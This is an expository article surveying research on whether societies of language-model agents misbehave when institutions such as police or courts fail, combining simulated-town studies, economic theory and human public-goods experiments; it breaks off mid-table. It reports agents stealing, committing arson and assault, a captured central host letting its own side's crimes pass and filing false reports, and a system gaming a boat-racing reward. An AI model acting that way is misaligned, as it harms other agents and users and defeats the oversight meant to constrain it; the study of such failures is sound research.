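# Institutional collapse as a trigger for misbehavior in AI agent societies

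## What an institution is in a society of AI agents, and how it can fail

An AI agent society is a group of programs that share an environment, affect one another and remember past dealings. Each program uses a large language model to choose its actions. Such groups usually run under rules. Researchers have begun to ask how much of the agents' good conduct depends on those rules, and whether agents start to steal, lie or take too much when the rules stop working.

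*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a simulated town where ten agents live for 15 days with a constitution, a town hall and a police station. Theft is illegal, and an agent whose money is stolen can file a complaint at the police station, but the software only stores the complaint. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town from its published prompts and logs in *Guardrails Between Agents*, and they report that complaints in the original had no effect and that no crime led to a punishment. The designers deliberately left out enforcement to see how far agents would keep shared rules without it. If agents in such a town steal, possible explanations include the ineffective police station, the language model behind the agents and the wording of their instructions.

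### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is software that runs the model in a loop. At each turn the software assembles a prompt, the model names a tool and supplies its inputs, the software runs the tool, and the result goes into the next prompt. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual parts of an agent as a profile, a memory, some means of planning and a set of tools.

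In Emergence World, the profile is a role such as conflict mediator or resource strategist. The prompt also includes the agent's location, relationships, stored memories and current needs. One of these needs is energy, and an agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Each agent has three kinds of memory: a timestamped record of events, a diary it writes itself, and a file on every other agent with labels for trust and past conflict. It can choose among more than 120 tools.

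An agent's memory has to be stored outside the model because the model's weights do not change while the agent runs. Bădică and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a model the name of a company's new chief executive. The model uses that name for the rest of the session, but the next user gets the old answer. Likewise, an agent that paid a fine yesterday can take it into account today only if today's prompt contains some trace of it.

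Tools set the limits of what an agent can do. An agent in the town can vote only at the town hall, and the software blocks the call from anywhere else, whatever the model's reasoning. The software does allow stealing, although it is described as a criminal act in the tool's description, and each theft moves up to ten credits (the town's money) from the victim to the thief.

### Institutions, norms, sanctions and dispositions

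The economic historian North (1993), in *Economic Performance through Time*, defined institutions as the constraints that people devise to structure their dealings: formal rules, informal norms and "their enforcement characteristics". Enforcement matters most here, because on this definition a law with a working court is a different institution from the same law without one. An institution is a rule together with the arrangements for making, monitoring and applying it, such as a vote, a court or a reputation record. North also distinguished institutions, the rules of the game, from organizations, the players. An organization can keep running after the institution it serves has failed, as when a police station stays open but the law against theft is not enforced.

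The agents who live under an institution are a separate matter again. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, write the behavior in a given run as

B = Run(L, C, Π, ξ)

where L is the institution, C is what the agents and their environment are capable of, Π is the agents' objectives, beliefs and decision rules, and ξ is whatever chance events come from outside. A well-made institution can therefore do badly with one population and well with another. Nor can an observer always work backwards from B to L. Gurney and Morstatter ran 64 route-planning tasks under three different institutions, and the routes and completion times came out identical. Only the facts about who owned a skill, who owed the work and who received the payment differed.

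A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group behave and ought to behave. Norms don't need an official to enforce them; people mostly keep to a queue without one. Norms can differ from written rules. For example, every agent in a town may have read that theft is a crime and still expect its neighbors to steal.

A sanction is a penalty that others impose on an agent for breaking a rule. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) instead defines sanctions for language-model agents by their effect. Under this definition, a sanction is information with a social cause that enters an agent's context and makes it less likely to do the forbidden act than the alternative, when it would otherwise have been more likely to. This differs from a reward in training, which is a number used to adjust the model. The definition also covers onlookers, because hearing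 about a punishment adds text to their context too. A fine that lowers an agent's balance without changing its conduct is a failed sanction under the first definition, but not a sanction at all under the second. The first is more useful for the evidence on enforcement because it leaves open whether sanctions work.

Sanctions are a form of deterrence, which penalizes violations after they happen. Prevention makes a violation impossible, as when software refuses a vote cast from the wrong building. Researchers on multi-agent systems call prevention "regimentation", and *Institutional AI* (2026) lists it alongside enforcement and the revision of rules that have failed. Prevention is limited when a rule concerns a physical state. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) points out that software can then refuse a bad command but cannot guarantee the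 state itself. A building could exceed its carbon budget even if its controller rejected every wasteful command.

A disposition is what a model tends to do because of its training and prompt, whatever consequences others impose.

### Training, prompt and outside consequences

An agent may keep a rule because training made the model reluctant to break it, because the prompt tells it to, or because others will respond if it breaks the rule. Hyland-Wood and colleagues similarly distinguish controls inside the model, controls around one agent, and controls at the point where one agent's action reaches another. Whoever runs an agent chooses its model and writes its prompt. Agents with other owners control neither, so rule-keeping among strangers depends more on how others respond to violations.

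These sources are hard to tell apart by observing an agent's behavior. The prompt in Emergence World says that physical violence is criminal, but the same passage lists punching and intimidating among the ways to "assert social dominance" and so refill the agent's need for influence. The description of the punching tool adds that assault "may result in consequences", but there were none. An agent that never punched anyone may have run on a peaceable model, followed the instruction, or reacted to an empty threat, and the log would look the same in each case. Removing real enforcement can only change behavior that depended on enforcement or the expectation of it.

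### Six kinds of failure

An institution may be missing altogether. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) put agents in charge of a shared fishery where they could talk and agree on limits each month, but nobody could enforce the limits. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) count a population as a society only if it has shared rules and some way to settle disputes, as well as individual objectives, autonomy and a large scale. Their definition rules out the comparison that matters here, between agents with institutions and agents without them, though it is a reasonable standard for a mature society.

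An ineffective institution exists and does nothing, like the police station that files complaints and never acts on them.

In a deadlocked institution, the procedure works but the members cannot reach a decision. The town's constitution requires 70 percent of all agents to vote for a proposal, so in a population of ten, any four can block a proposal by voting against it or not voting. One version of the town, with models from several companies, came close to deadlock, though some proposals still passed. Its agents voted more than those in any other version, but approval stayed near 55 percent, the level below which Akkil and colleagues describe a town as gridlocked.

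A captured enforcer exempts its own side or punishes the innocent. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided their agents among three organizations and let one of them run the central host, the server that ruled on actions and complaints. When that host cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own organization's agents. It upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. To a victim, the unpunished crimes and rejected complaints look much like ineffective policing, but capture also produces false convictions.

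Withdrawal means that a working institution stops. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), some groups of people played ten rounds in which they could punish one another, then ten in which they could not. Unlike people who never had the institution, these players had already played under it when it was removed.

Finally, agents may destroy an institution or the place it needs to operate. Arson in Emergence World closes a building for four hours and forces everyone out. In the version with mixed models, one agent burned the library twice, which shut off the research tools there. A fire at the town hall would suspend voting in the same way. Such cases make it harder to study whether institutional collapse causes misbehavior, because the act that causes the collapse is itself a crime.

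### Two games

Much of the evidence comes from games simple enough to write down. In the public goods game of Fehr and Gächter, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally among all four, whoever contributed. If player *i* contributes g tokens, the payoff is

π = 20 − g + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions)

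because 1.6 divided by four is 0.4. A token in the pot thus returns 0.4 to the player who gave it and 1.6 to the group.

| The other three players | Payoff for contributing 20 | Payoff for contributing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| each contribute 20 | 32 | 44 |
| contribute nothing | 8 | 20 |

If everyone contributes fully, everyone earns 32. A lone free-rider, who takes a share of the pot without contributing, earns 44 and leaves the other three with 24 each. Each player earns 12 more by keeping their tokens, whatever the others do, but if all four keep them, each ends with 20.

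Punishment can remove the advantage of free-riding. In Fehr and Gächter's version, each punishment point removes a tenth of the target's earnings from the round, and the first point costs the punisher one token. If the three contributors each assign one point to the lone free-rider, the free-rider's earnings fall from 44 tokens to 30.8, which is less than contributing would have earned. But each punisher's earnings drop from 24 to 23, and each would have earned more by leaving the punishment to the other two.

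In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven AI agents play the game with the same 20 tokens and the same multiplier. Each token spent on punishment removed three from the target. The prompts suggested no goal or norm, so that any cooperation would have to come from the models and the payoffs.

With a common-pool resource, players take from a shared stock instead of giving to one. In the fishery of Piatti and colleagues, the lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. After each month's harvest the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit, but if it falls below 5 tons the fishery is finished. Five fishers can each take 10 tons a month forever, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. If one of them takes 20 tons a month instead, the first harvest is 60 tons, and the remaining 40 grow back to only 80. A second harvest of 60 leaves 20 tons, which grow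 to 40. In the third month the fishers empty the lake when they try to take 60 tons again.

Each round of the public goods game starts afresh with 20 tokens, whereas taking too much from the lake in one month leaves less for the next.

### Telling cause from effect

If theft is most common in the towns where voting has broken down, the institutional failure may have caused the misbehavior, because agents no longer faced a penalty that would have deterred them. The misbehavior may also have come first and destroyed the institution, through arson or through feuds that made agreement impossible. Or a third factor, such as the model, the prompt or scarcity, may have produced both. Agents in Emergence World start with three credits and must spend credits to recharge their energy, so the need for credits could drive an agent to steal and also keep it away from the town hall. More than one of these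 explanations can be true at once. In the fishery, overfishing creates a shortage, and the shortage gives everyone a reason to grab what is left.

An experimenter testing whether institutional failure causes misbehavior has to change the institution, hold the model, prompt and resources fixed, and decide which agents get which institution. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, the agents chose each round whether to join a group with sanctions or one without, so high contributions in the first group could mean that sanctions work or that agents ready to contribute chose that group. Fehr and Gächter assigned the conditions themselves and reversed their order for some groups, which guards against mistaking fatigue or learning for the effect of losing punishment.

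To test whether misbehavior causes institutional collapse, researchers need to change agents' conduct while the institution is still sound. Piatti and colleagues came close to this by adding a greedy newcomer to a fishing community that had had three months to settle on its habits. Seeing misbehavior come before collapse is weaker evidence, because a shortage could cause both, raising theft on Monday and emptying the town hall on Wednesday.

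Testing the third factor means keeping the institution fixed and varying the model, the prompt or the scarcity. Emergence World varied the model. Every version of the town had the same idle police station, so the station cannot explain why the versions differed, though it may have affected all of them. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run for each version and make no causal claim about the models. Hyland-Wood and colleagues instead kept a single family of models and varied the enforcement. Runs with identical rules differed so much that one run per condition would have told them little.

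Even both kinds of experiment together are incomplete, because enforcement may matter a great deal for one model and hardly at all for another. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, ran both kinds in a simulated mining settlement. When they kept the inhabitants fixed as simple deterministic programs, adding one rule about evidence cut the verdicts that blamed an innocent party for sabotage from 44 to 4 out of 107. When they kept the institution fixed and replaced the inhabitants with a language model, the amount of work done changed sharply, but the settlement's ledger still never accepted the same piece of work twice. They note that this is not a crossed design, in which every kind of agent meets every kind of institution. A crossed design for two models and a police station that either works or does not would need four kinds of town, each run several times.

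## Theory: why rules hold and when they stop holding

Whether a working police station would have changed anything in Emergence World depends on why agents keep rules. Economists, sociologists and legal scholars have given four main explanations for why people do. People may fear a penalty, or they may want to keep partners who would leave if they cheated. They may obey a law because they expect everyone else, including the police, to act on it. Or they may have absorbed the rule so thoroughly that they follow it even when nobody is watching. These explanations imply different outcomes after an institution fails.

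### Deterrence

The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated crime as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offense if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offense as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offense (including any pleasure in it), p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U converts income into utility. For someone indifferent to risk this reduces to Y − pf. If G is the gain over the best lawful alternative, the offense pays when G > pf.

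In the public goods game, a player who withholds 20 tokens gains 12, so deterrence requires pf, the probability of punishment times the size of the penalty, to be at least 12. A penalty that always follows must be at least 12 tokens, and one that follows half the time must be at least 24. A penalty that follows one time in ten would have to be at least 120, but a lone free-rider earns only 44 tokens and cannot lose more than that. Once the probability of punishment falls below 12/44, or about 27 percent, no penalty available in the game is large enough.

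When the players do the punishing themselves, the penalty exceeds the gain from free-riding by only a thin margin. In Fehr and Gächter's version, a lone free-rider gains 12 tokens and loses 13.2 if each of the three contributors assigns one point. If one contributor leaves the punishing to the others, the free-rider loses only 8.8 tokens and ends with 35.2, compared with 32 for contributing. If each contributor assigns a point with probability q, the expected penalty is 13.2q tokens, which exceeds the gain only when q is above roughly 91 percent.

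Becker noted that people with experience of the courts tend to think the chance of conviction (p) matters more to offenders than the size of the punishment (f). For someone indifferent to risk, only the product pf matters, so if offenders respond more to p than to f, that implies they like risk. Becker cites estimates for seven felonies across American states, which mostly showed a greater response to p. He also noted that a government could cut offenses almost at will by making conviction nearly certain and the penalty larger than the gain. Police and courts are expensive, which is why governments don't do this. Expense is less of an obstacle in a simulated town, where the software already logs every act.

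If deterrence alone keeps agents from offending, offenses should rise as soon as agents learn that enforcement has stopped and fall as soon as they learn that it has resumed. Past enforcement should make no difference, so a town that never had police should behave like one that has just lost them, provided the agents in both have the same options and estimate p the same. Becker also allowed for other influences, including lawful income and a person's "law-abidingness". An agent that cannot earn enough credits to recharge has a poor lawful alternative, so a given police force deters it less.

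### Repeated dealing and reputation

People also keep agreements because they want to deal with each other again. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or cheat. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperator gets T and the victim gets S, with T > R > P > S. In a single round, cheating is better whatever the other player does.

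Now suppose the players meet round after round, and each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. Each cooperates until the other cheats, and from then on cheats forever. Permanent cooperation is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating today brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

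Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the public goods game, T is 44, R is 32 and P is 20, so the threshold for δ is 12/24, or one half, if all four players stop contributing for good after anyone free-rides. δ can also be read as the probability of another round, in which case a 50% chance after each round is just enough to sustain contributions. If the players know which round is last, everyone free-rides in that round because no one can be punished afterward. Contributing in the round before then can't affect what happens in the last round, so everyone free-rides there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

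This threat works only if the victim meets the cheat again, and traveling merchants often didn't meet the same partner twice. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how strangers could trade honestly without a state to enforce their contracts. In their game, honest trade pays each side 1, cheating an honest partner pays α (more than 1) and costs the victim β, and mutual cheating pays nothing. If the same two traders keep meeting, the threshold above becomes (α − 1)/α.

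They first showed that honesty can survive even when the same two merchants never meet twice, if every merchant knows how the current partner behaved last time and punishes those who cheated, and if δ is at least the larger of β/(1 + β) and (α − 1)/(1 + β). They then showed that if no two merchants ever meet again and nobody knows anything about a partner's past, everyone cheats at every opportunity, however patient they are.

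Their remedy is a judge who keeps records and has no police. Before a trade, a merchant pays a fee Q to ask whether the other party has any unpaid judgments, and refuses to trade honestly with anyone who has. A merchant who asked first and was then cheated can pay a cost C to bring a case. The judge awards damages, which the cheat is free not to pay. But an unpaid judgment stays on the record and costs the cheat all future honest trade. Some level of damages will sustain honesty if

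(1 − Q) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ the larger of (α − 1) and f(C)

where f(C) is what it costs a cheat to pay damages of C. The left side is the value of future trade, which has to outweigh both the temptation to cheat and the smallest award that makes complaining worthwhile. In one of their examples, cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, asking costs a third of the honest profit, and half of any payment is lost in transfer. The system still works when δ is 0.9.

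On this account, losing the records does more damage than losing the police. Without the list of unpaid judgments, strangers would have no reason to be honest, though pairs who traded often could still hold each other accountable.

Milgrom and colleagues also considered a judge who threatens to invent an unpaid judgment unless a merchant pays a bribe. If merchants expect one payment to bring endless further demands, they refuse and take their business away, and the judge loses the fees. Milgrom and colleagues thought it would be harder to stop a judge from taking bribes to hide a real judgment, since the judge and the cheat both gain. The protection against extortion also depends on merchants being free to stay away. Agents lack that freedom if they have to send every action through one server, like the one that cheated in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' experiment.

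Scholars disagree about how far merchants relied on reputation alone. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, described a coalition of eleventh-century Maghribi traders who kept their overseas agents honest through shared expectations and a steady exchange of information. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, replied that none of the examples shows that the coalition existed, and that the traders also took disputes to formal courts. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) reject the broader idea that private arrangements successfully replaced public ones, including at the Champagne fairs, which inspired the judge in the model. Milgrom and colleagues themselves mention that the fairs controlled entry and jailed merchants caught cheating. This criticism doesn't affect the theorems, which only show what is possible, but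 the history is poor evidence that reputation can replace courts.

### Law as a shared expectation

Becker's condition takes p as given, although p depends on whether police officers, judges and witnesses do their part. In *Why some laws are obeyed, and some are almost ignored*, the economist Kaushik Basu asks why putting ink on paper should change anyone's behavior. Sometimes it hardly does. In India's public distribution system, which supplies subsidized grain, about 54 percent of the grain was diverted in 2004–5 and 44 percent in 2007–8 (Basu 2018, *The Republic of Beliefs*).

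Basu treats officials as players in the same game as citizens. A new law works by changing what people expect one another to do. It does not give anyone a new move or, by itself, change the payoff from any combination of moves. A speed limit holds if drivers expect the police to fine speeding and the police expect trouble from their superiors for ignoring it. With the same statute and the same number of officers, the limit fails if everyone expects everyone else to ignore it.

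Hadfield and Weingast apply similar reasoning to communities with no central enforcer. Their model has one seller and two buyers, and the seller changes its conduct only if both buyers boycott it together. As an invented example, suppose each buyer loses 2 by boycotting and gains 5 from better treatment later if both boycott. A buyer who thinks the other will join with probability b expects a net gain of 5b − 2, and so joins only if b is above 0.4. Two buyers with the power to punish the seller will therefore not use it if each is too doubtful that the other will join.

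The buyers also have to agree on what counts as cheating. In this model, law supplies one public classification of right and wrong conduct, and the body that supplies it needs no power to punish. A buyer who does not join a justified boycott does lasting damage, because the other buyer takes it as a sign that the arrangement has lost its support.

Acemoglu and Jackson (2014), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, show how this can make law-breaking snowball. In their model people meet in random pairs. The authorities detect some offenses directly and otherwise rely on reports from partners. Offenders cannot report anyone, since a report would draw attention to their own conduct. If the authorities catch a share η on their own, a share s of the population breaks the law, and every law-abiding partner reports, an offender's chance of being caught is

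p = η + (1 − η)(1 − s)

Suppose η is 10 percent, an offender gains 12 and the fine is 20. When a tenth of the population breaks the law, p is 91 percent and the expected fine is 18.2, which is more than the gain. When nine tenths break it, p is 19 percent and the expected fine is 3.8, which is less than the gain. With the same fine and the same police force, breaking the law becomes profitable once more than about 44 percent of the population does it.

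Acemoglu and Jackson's main historical example is dueling. Louis XIII banned it in France in 1626, but French officers fought about 10,000 duels in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign, with over 4,000 deaths. The authorities depended on reports from participants and bystanders, whose own circles approved of dueling. The model also implies that a sudden strict law can backfire. If it forbids something most people already do, most potential witnesses become offenders and may stop reporting other crimes too. Acemoglu and Jackson find that gradual tightening can succeed where an abrupt ban fails.

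If rules rest on shared expectations, agents can lose those expectations while the institutions that enforce the rules still work. A rumor that nobody reports theft any more could raise theft in a town with a working police station. If the station did break down, repairing it might not be enough to reduce theft again, because agents would also have to believe that the others trusted it.

### Cascades

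The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied how such changes spread when people differ. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone. Joining becomes safer as a riot grows, since the chance of arrest falls, and people differ in how much safety they need. If F(x) is the share of people with thresholds at or below x, and r(t) is the share who have joined by time t, then

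r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when r no longer changes.

Granovetter used a crowd of 100, but ten agents are enough to show the effect. Suppose that in town A their thresholds for stealing are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first agent steals unprompted, so the agent with threshold 1 joins. With two agents stealing, the agent with threshold 2 joins, and eventually all ten steal. Town B is identical except that the agent with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead. The first agent steals, but nobody follows. Suppose also that working police raise every threshold by one.

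| | Thresholds without police | Thieves with police | Thieves without police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Town B | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 1 |

Withdrawing the police has ten times the effect in town A that it has in town B, although the towns' average thresholds differ by only a tenth of a point. A reporter might describe town A as full of thieves and town B as law-abiding except for one resident. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". A small difference between agents can also determine how a simulation ends, which is a reason to run each version of a simulated town many times.

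A single mistake can move Town B from one thief to ten. If one of the two agents with threshold 2 steals by mistake, there are two thieves, so the other agent with threshold 2 joins them, and the cascade continues until there are ten. Each thief then sees nine others stealing, which is enough to keep them all stealing. The town can therefore settle at either one thief or ten.

### Internalized norms and self-government

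Some people keep rules that nobody enforces. Legal scholars, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out, count guilt and shame as sanctions alongside fines and lost business. If breaking a rule costs a person g in guilt, Becker's condition for an offense becomes

G > pf + g

A player in the public goods game with g of 15 would contribute without any punishment, since free-riding gains only 12. A player with g of 5 would contribute only while the expected penalty was at least 7. The two behave the same while enforcement works, but only the first keeps contributing when it stops. If enough people are like the first player, good conduct continues after the institution collapses.

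Sanctions may also weaken the norm they support. Suppose a player with g of 13 contributes freely, and the group then introduces a fine with an expected cost of 6. If the player comes to see the fine as a price for free-riding and g drops to 4, g and the fine total only 10, and the player gains by free-riding. The guilt may not return if the group later abolishes the fine.

*Laws and Norms* models how honor and stigma interact with material incentives, and offers one possible mechanism. People earn respect for good conduct when others take it as a sign of character, and a fine makes others less sure that it is one.

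Hadfield and Weingast object that attributing obedience to a taste for obedience does not explain where the taste comes from. For language models, at least part of the answer is their training, first on human writing and then on examples or ratings of good conduct. It is unclear how well a taste acquired this way lasts in a town where agents gain by stealing.

Shared norms among people usually have a long history. North observed in the lecture quoted earlier that a government can change formal rules overnight, while informal norms change gradually. A country that copies another's formal rules can therefore get very different results. An agent town is an extreme case because its agents receive a constitution on the first day and have no common past, only whatever norms their models bring from training.

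The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users governed themselves, in some cases for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to share:

- The limits of the resource, and who may use it, are clear.
- The rules fit local conditions, and what users take is in proportion to what they contribute.
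- Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
- Monitors watch the resource and its users, and they answer to the users or are users themselves.
- Sanctions start small and grow with the seriousness and number of offenses.
- Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
- Outside authorities respect the users' right to organize.
- In larger systems, small units of government sit inside bigger ones.

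The resource users Ostrom studied mostly kept the rules as long as others did too. Monitoring let them see whether others were complying, and a small first fine could bring an offender back into compliance without starting a feud. On this view, a community that loses its monitors may decline slowly as users come to suspect one another. Ostrom drew the conditions from case studies and did not claim that all of them were necessary. Agents in Emergence World had a say in the rules but faced no sanctions.

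How much a community needs formal government also depends on its members. In *Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents*, Richards, Cowser and colleagues (2026) simulated societies of 20 members who could keep their tokens, give them to others or use them to attack. The members followed an algorithm fitted to human play and were not language models. A government player could tax, punish and redistribute, and the researchers searched for the settings that best served various goals.

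When members started with equal wealth, the governments that served citizens best held at most 3 percent of the society's wealth, and stronger ones reduced growth. When four of the 20 members were coordinated thieves, the best governments held between 27 and 30.5 percent. Removing a government would therefore do citizens little harm in the first society but a great deal in the second. Richards and colleagues present these results for comparison with political theories, since very different models can produce the same output.

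### Why a trained objective is incomplete

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give another reason why agents might need institutions, one that doesn't depend on bad motives. They compare the reward function used to train an AI system to a contract. An ideal contract would specify what happens in every situation, but real contracts leave gaps because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and a court cannot verify some of what matters. Designers of reward functions face similar limits. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle a group of targets without finishing the race.

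Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. After training, someone puts a vase in its path. The reward function does not mention vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases either walks around it. The worker knows that the employer could charge for the breakage, that a bad reputation would mean losing future jobs, and that breaking things is wrong. Courts and customs have in effect added a term to the contract against breaking things.

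A designer cannot fix this by adding the rule "don't break vases". The boxes might hold medical equipment that injured people need at once, and then a broken vase would not matter. Or the vase might be sacred to those people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need normative resources from outside the reward function, and that AI systems will need to be able to consult them as people do.

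The argument dates from 2018 and concerns a robot that knows only its reward. A language model has learned from its training text how people usually treat vases, so it would probably walk around this one. But knowing what people usually think doesn't replace a ruling when agents disagree. Two agents with different owners may fill the same gap in the rules differently, each to its owner's advantage, and neither has the authority to decide. A working court in Emergence World could have settled whether the ban on violence overrode the prompt's suggestion to punch for influence.

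If institutions do this for agents, their failure should show up mainly in new or ambiguous situations. Agents would still refuse to commit plain theft, but they would have more disputes over unclear ownership or loosely worded promises, so counting only obvious crimes would miss most of the damage.

### Telling the accounts apart

Several of these accounts may be true at once, and withdrawing the police tests only some of the differences between them. Other changes to a town would distinguish them better. The table lists what each account implies if it alone is true.

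| Change to the town | Deterrence | Reputation | Shared expectation | Internalized norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police openly stop punishing, but records stay public | Offenses rise at once | Little change | Depends on whether agents expect others to keep punishing | Little change |
| Someone erases the records, but fines continue | No change | Agents start to cheat strangers | Little change while agents still expect enforcement | No change |
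| A false rumor spreads that most agents steal, while police work as before | No change if agents still trust the police | Little change | Offenses rise | Little change at first |
| Police return after a long absence | Offenses fall at once | Recovery as records build up | Offenses may stay high until beliefs change | No change, or worse conduct if fines weaken the norm |

### Whether the assumptions hold for language-model agents

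All of these theories were developed to explain human behavior. Deterrence requires that a penalty be a loss to whoever receives it, but a fine reaches a language-model agent as a lower number in its prompt. That number can affect its choices if the agent needs credits for something its instructions tell it to pursue, such as staying alive in Emergence World, or if the model has learned from human writing to act as people do when they risk punishment. Either mechanism could produce behavior that looks like deterrence, but the agent may not follow Becker's arithmetic, in which a guaranteed fine of 12 deters someone indifferent to risk as much as an even chance of a fine of 24.

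Some agents also have little to lose. An agent with three credits cannot pay a fine of ten, and an owner can replace a banned agent with a fresh copy. A penalty then has an effect only if it reaches the owner, who may well respond as Becker supposed, by changing the prompt or the model.

Reputation needs memory and a lasting identity. Software can store and search records easily, so Q, the merchant's fee for asking, could be close to zero. This makes agents better suited to the judge's system than medieval merchants were. But an agent that never uses its lookup tool is like a merchant who never asks. A cheat that can return under a new name also escapes its record, which is one reason control over entry mattered at the fairs. Patience is harder to apply to agents because a model has no obvious discount factor δ of its own. The weight it gives to future payoffs may depend on whether the prompt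 mentions later rounds.

The models of deterrence and repeated dealing also assume that preferences stay fixed between rounds, but an agent's working goals come partly from its prompt, which changes as messages and memories accumulate. After reading ten reports of theft, an agent may revise its estimate of the chance of being caught, or it may continue the pattern it has read. The first response fits the theory of shared expectation, while the second is closer to imitation and could happen even if theft brought no gain. An agent's output is also usually partly random, so its threshold is better treated as a probability of joining in that rises as more others do.

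Agents that run on the same model may also be more alike than the people in Granovetter's crowd. If all ten agents have a threshold of 3, one or two chance thefts lead to no others, but three lead everyone else to steal. A town of near-identical agents could therefore look stable through many small disturbances and then change all at once. Different roles, memories or models would spread the thresholds out.

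## Experiments and natural events with people: what happens when sanctions are removed

Deterrence theory predicts that a group that has just lost its punishments will behave like one that never had any. Economists and psychologists have made this comparison in the laboratory since the 1990s, mostly with the public goods game. A few police strikes and one mass arrest of police officers have created similar conditions in whole cities.

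### Losing punishment halfway through a game

In early 1996, 112 students in Zurich played Fehr and Gächter's ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in an order that differed between sessions. Forty of them, the "partners", stayed in the same group of four. The other 72, the "strangers", got new groupmates at random every round. The software shuffled the on-screen order of contributions, so even partners could not tell who had cheated in earlier rounds. Players learned of the second ten rounds only after finishing the first ten.

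| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The strangers who began with punishment gave about 12 tokens a round while it lasted. Their contributions fell in the first round without it and kept falling for several more before settling just below 2 tokens. Deterrence can explain the first drop, but it explains the later decline less well because the penalty was already zero. Fehr and Gächter suggest that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as others do and hate to contribute while others free-ride. When some players stop contributing, these people follow, much as the thieves do in Granovetter's model.

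Ten rounds with punishment had almost no lasting effect on the partners. The four groups that lost punishment then averaged about 7.4 tokens, compared with 7.6 in the six groups that had not yet had it. Strangers who lost punishment averaged 2.7 tokens in one session and 4.0 in another, compared with 4.5 in the only session that started without it. Having punishment and then losing it may have slightly reduced the strangers' contributions, but with only three sessions the difference could easily be chance.

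Many players paid to punish free-riders. When partners who had held something back were penalized, they gave more in the next round 89 percent of the time. Partners earned less with punishment than without it for the first three rounds, because they spent so much on penalties. By the last round they earned about 20 percent more, a gain that a three-round experiment would have missed.

### Who uses the punishment, and on whom

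In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), seven groups of 12 people played 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player chose to join either a community without sanctions or one whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. By the last round, 93 percent were in the community with sanctions. They contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens, while the few players in the other community contributed 3.2.

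In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The results met all their preregistered criteria in five of the cities. In Oxford, only 64 percent of players ended up in the community with sanctions, and in Warsaw, members of that community did not earn significantly more than the other players. Contributions in the last round were significantly higher with sanctions in every city.

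The gap between 19.3 and 3.2 may partly reflect who chose which community, so Fehr and Gächter's experiment, which assigned people to conditions, is better evidence of the effect of sanctions alone. The choice experiment shows that most people will leave a community without enforcement if they have another to join. Where people are free to move, members may leave a failed institution before much misconduct appears.

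Punishment does not help every population. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds under each condition, and each token a member spent on punishment reduced the target's earnings by three tokens.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
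|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

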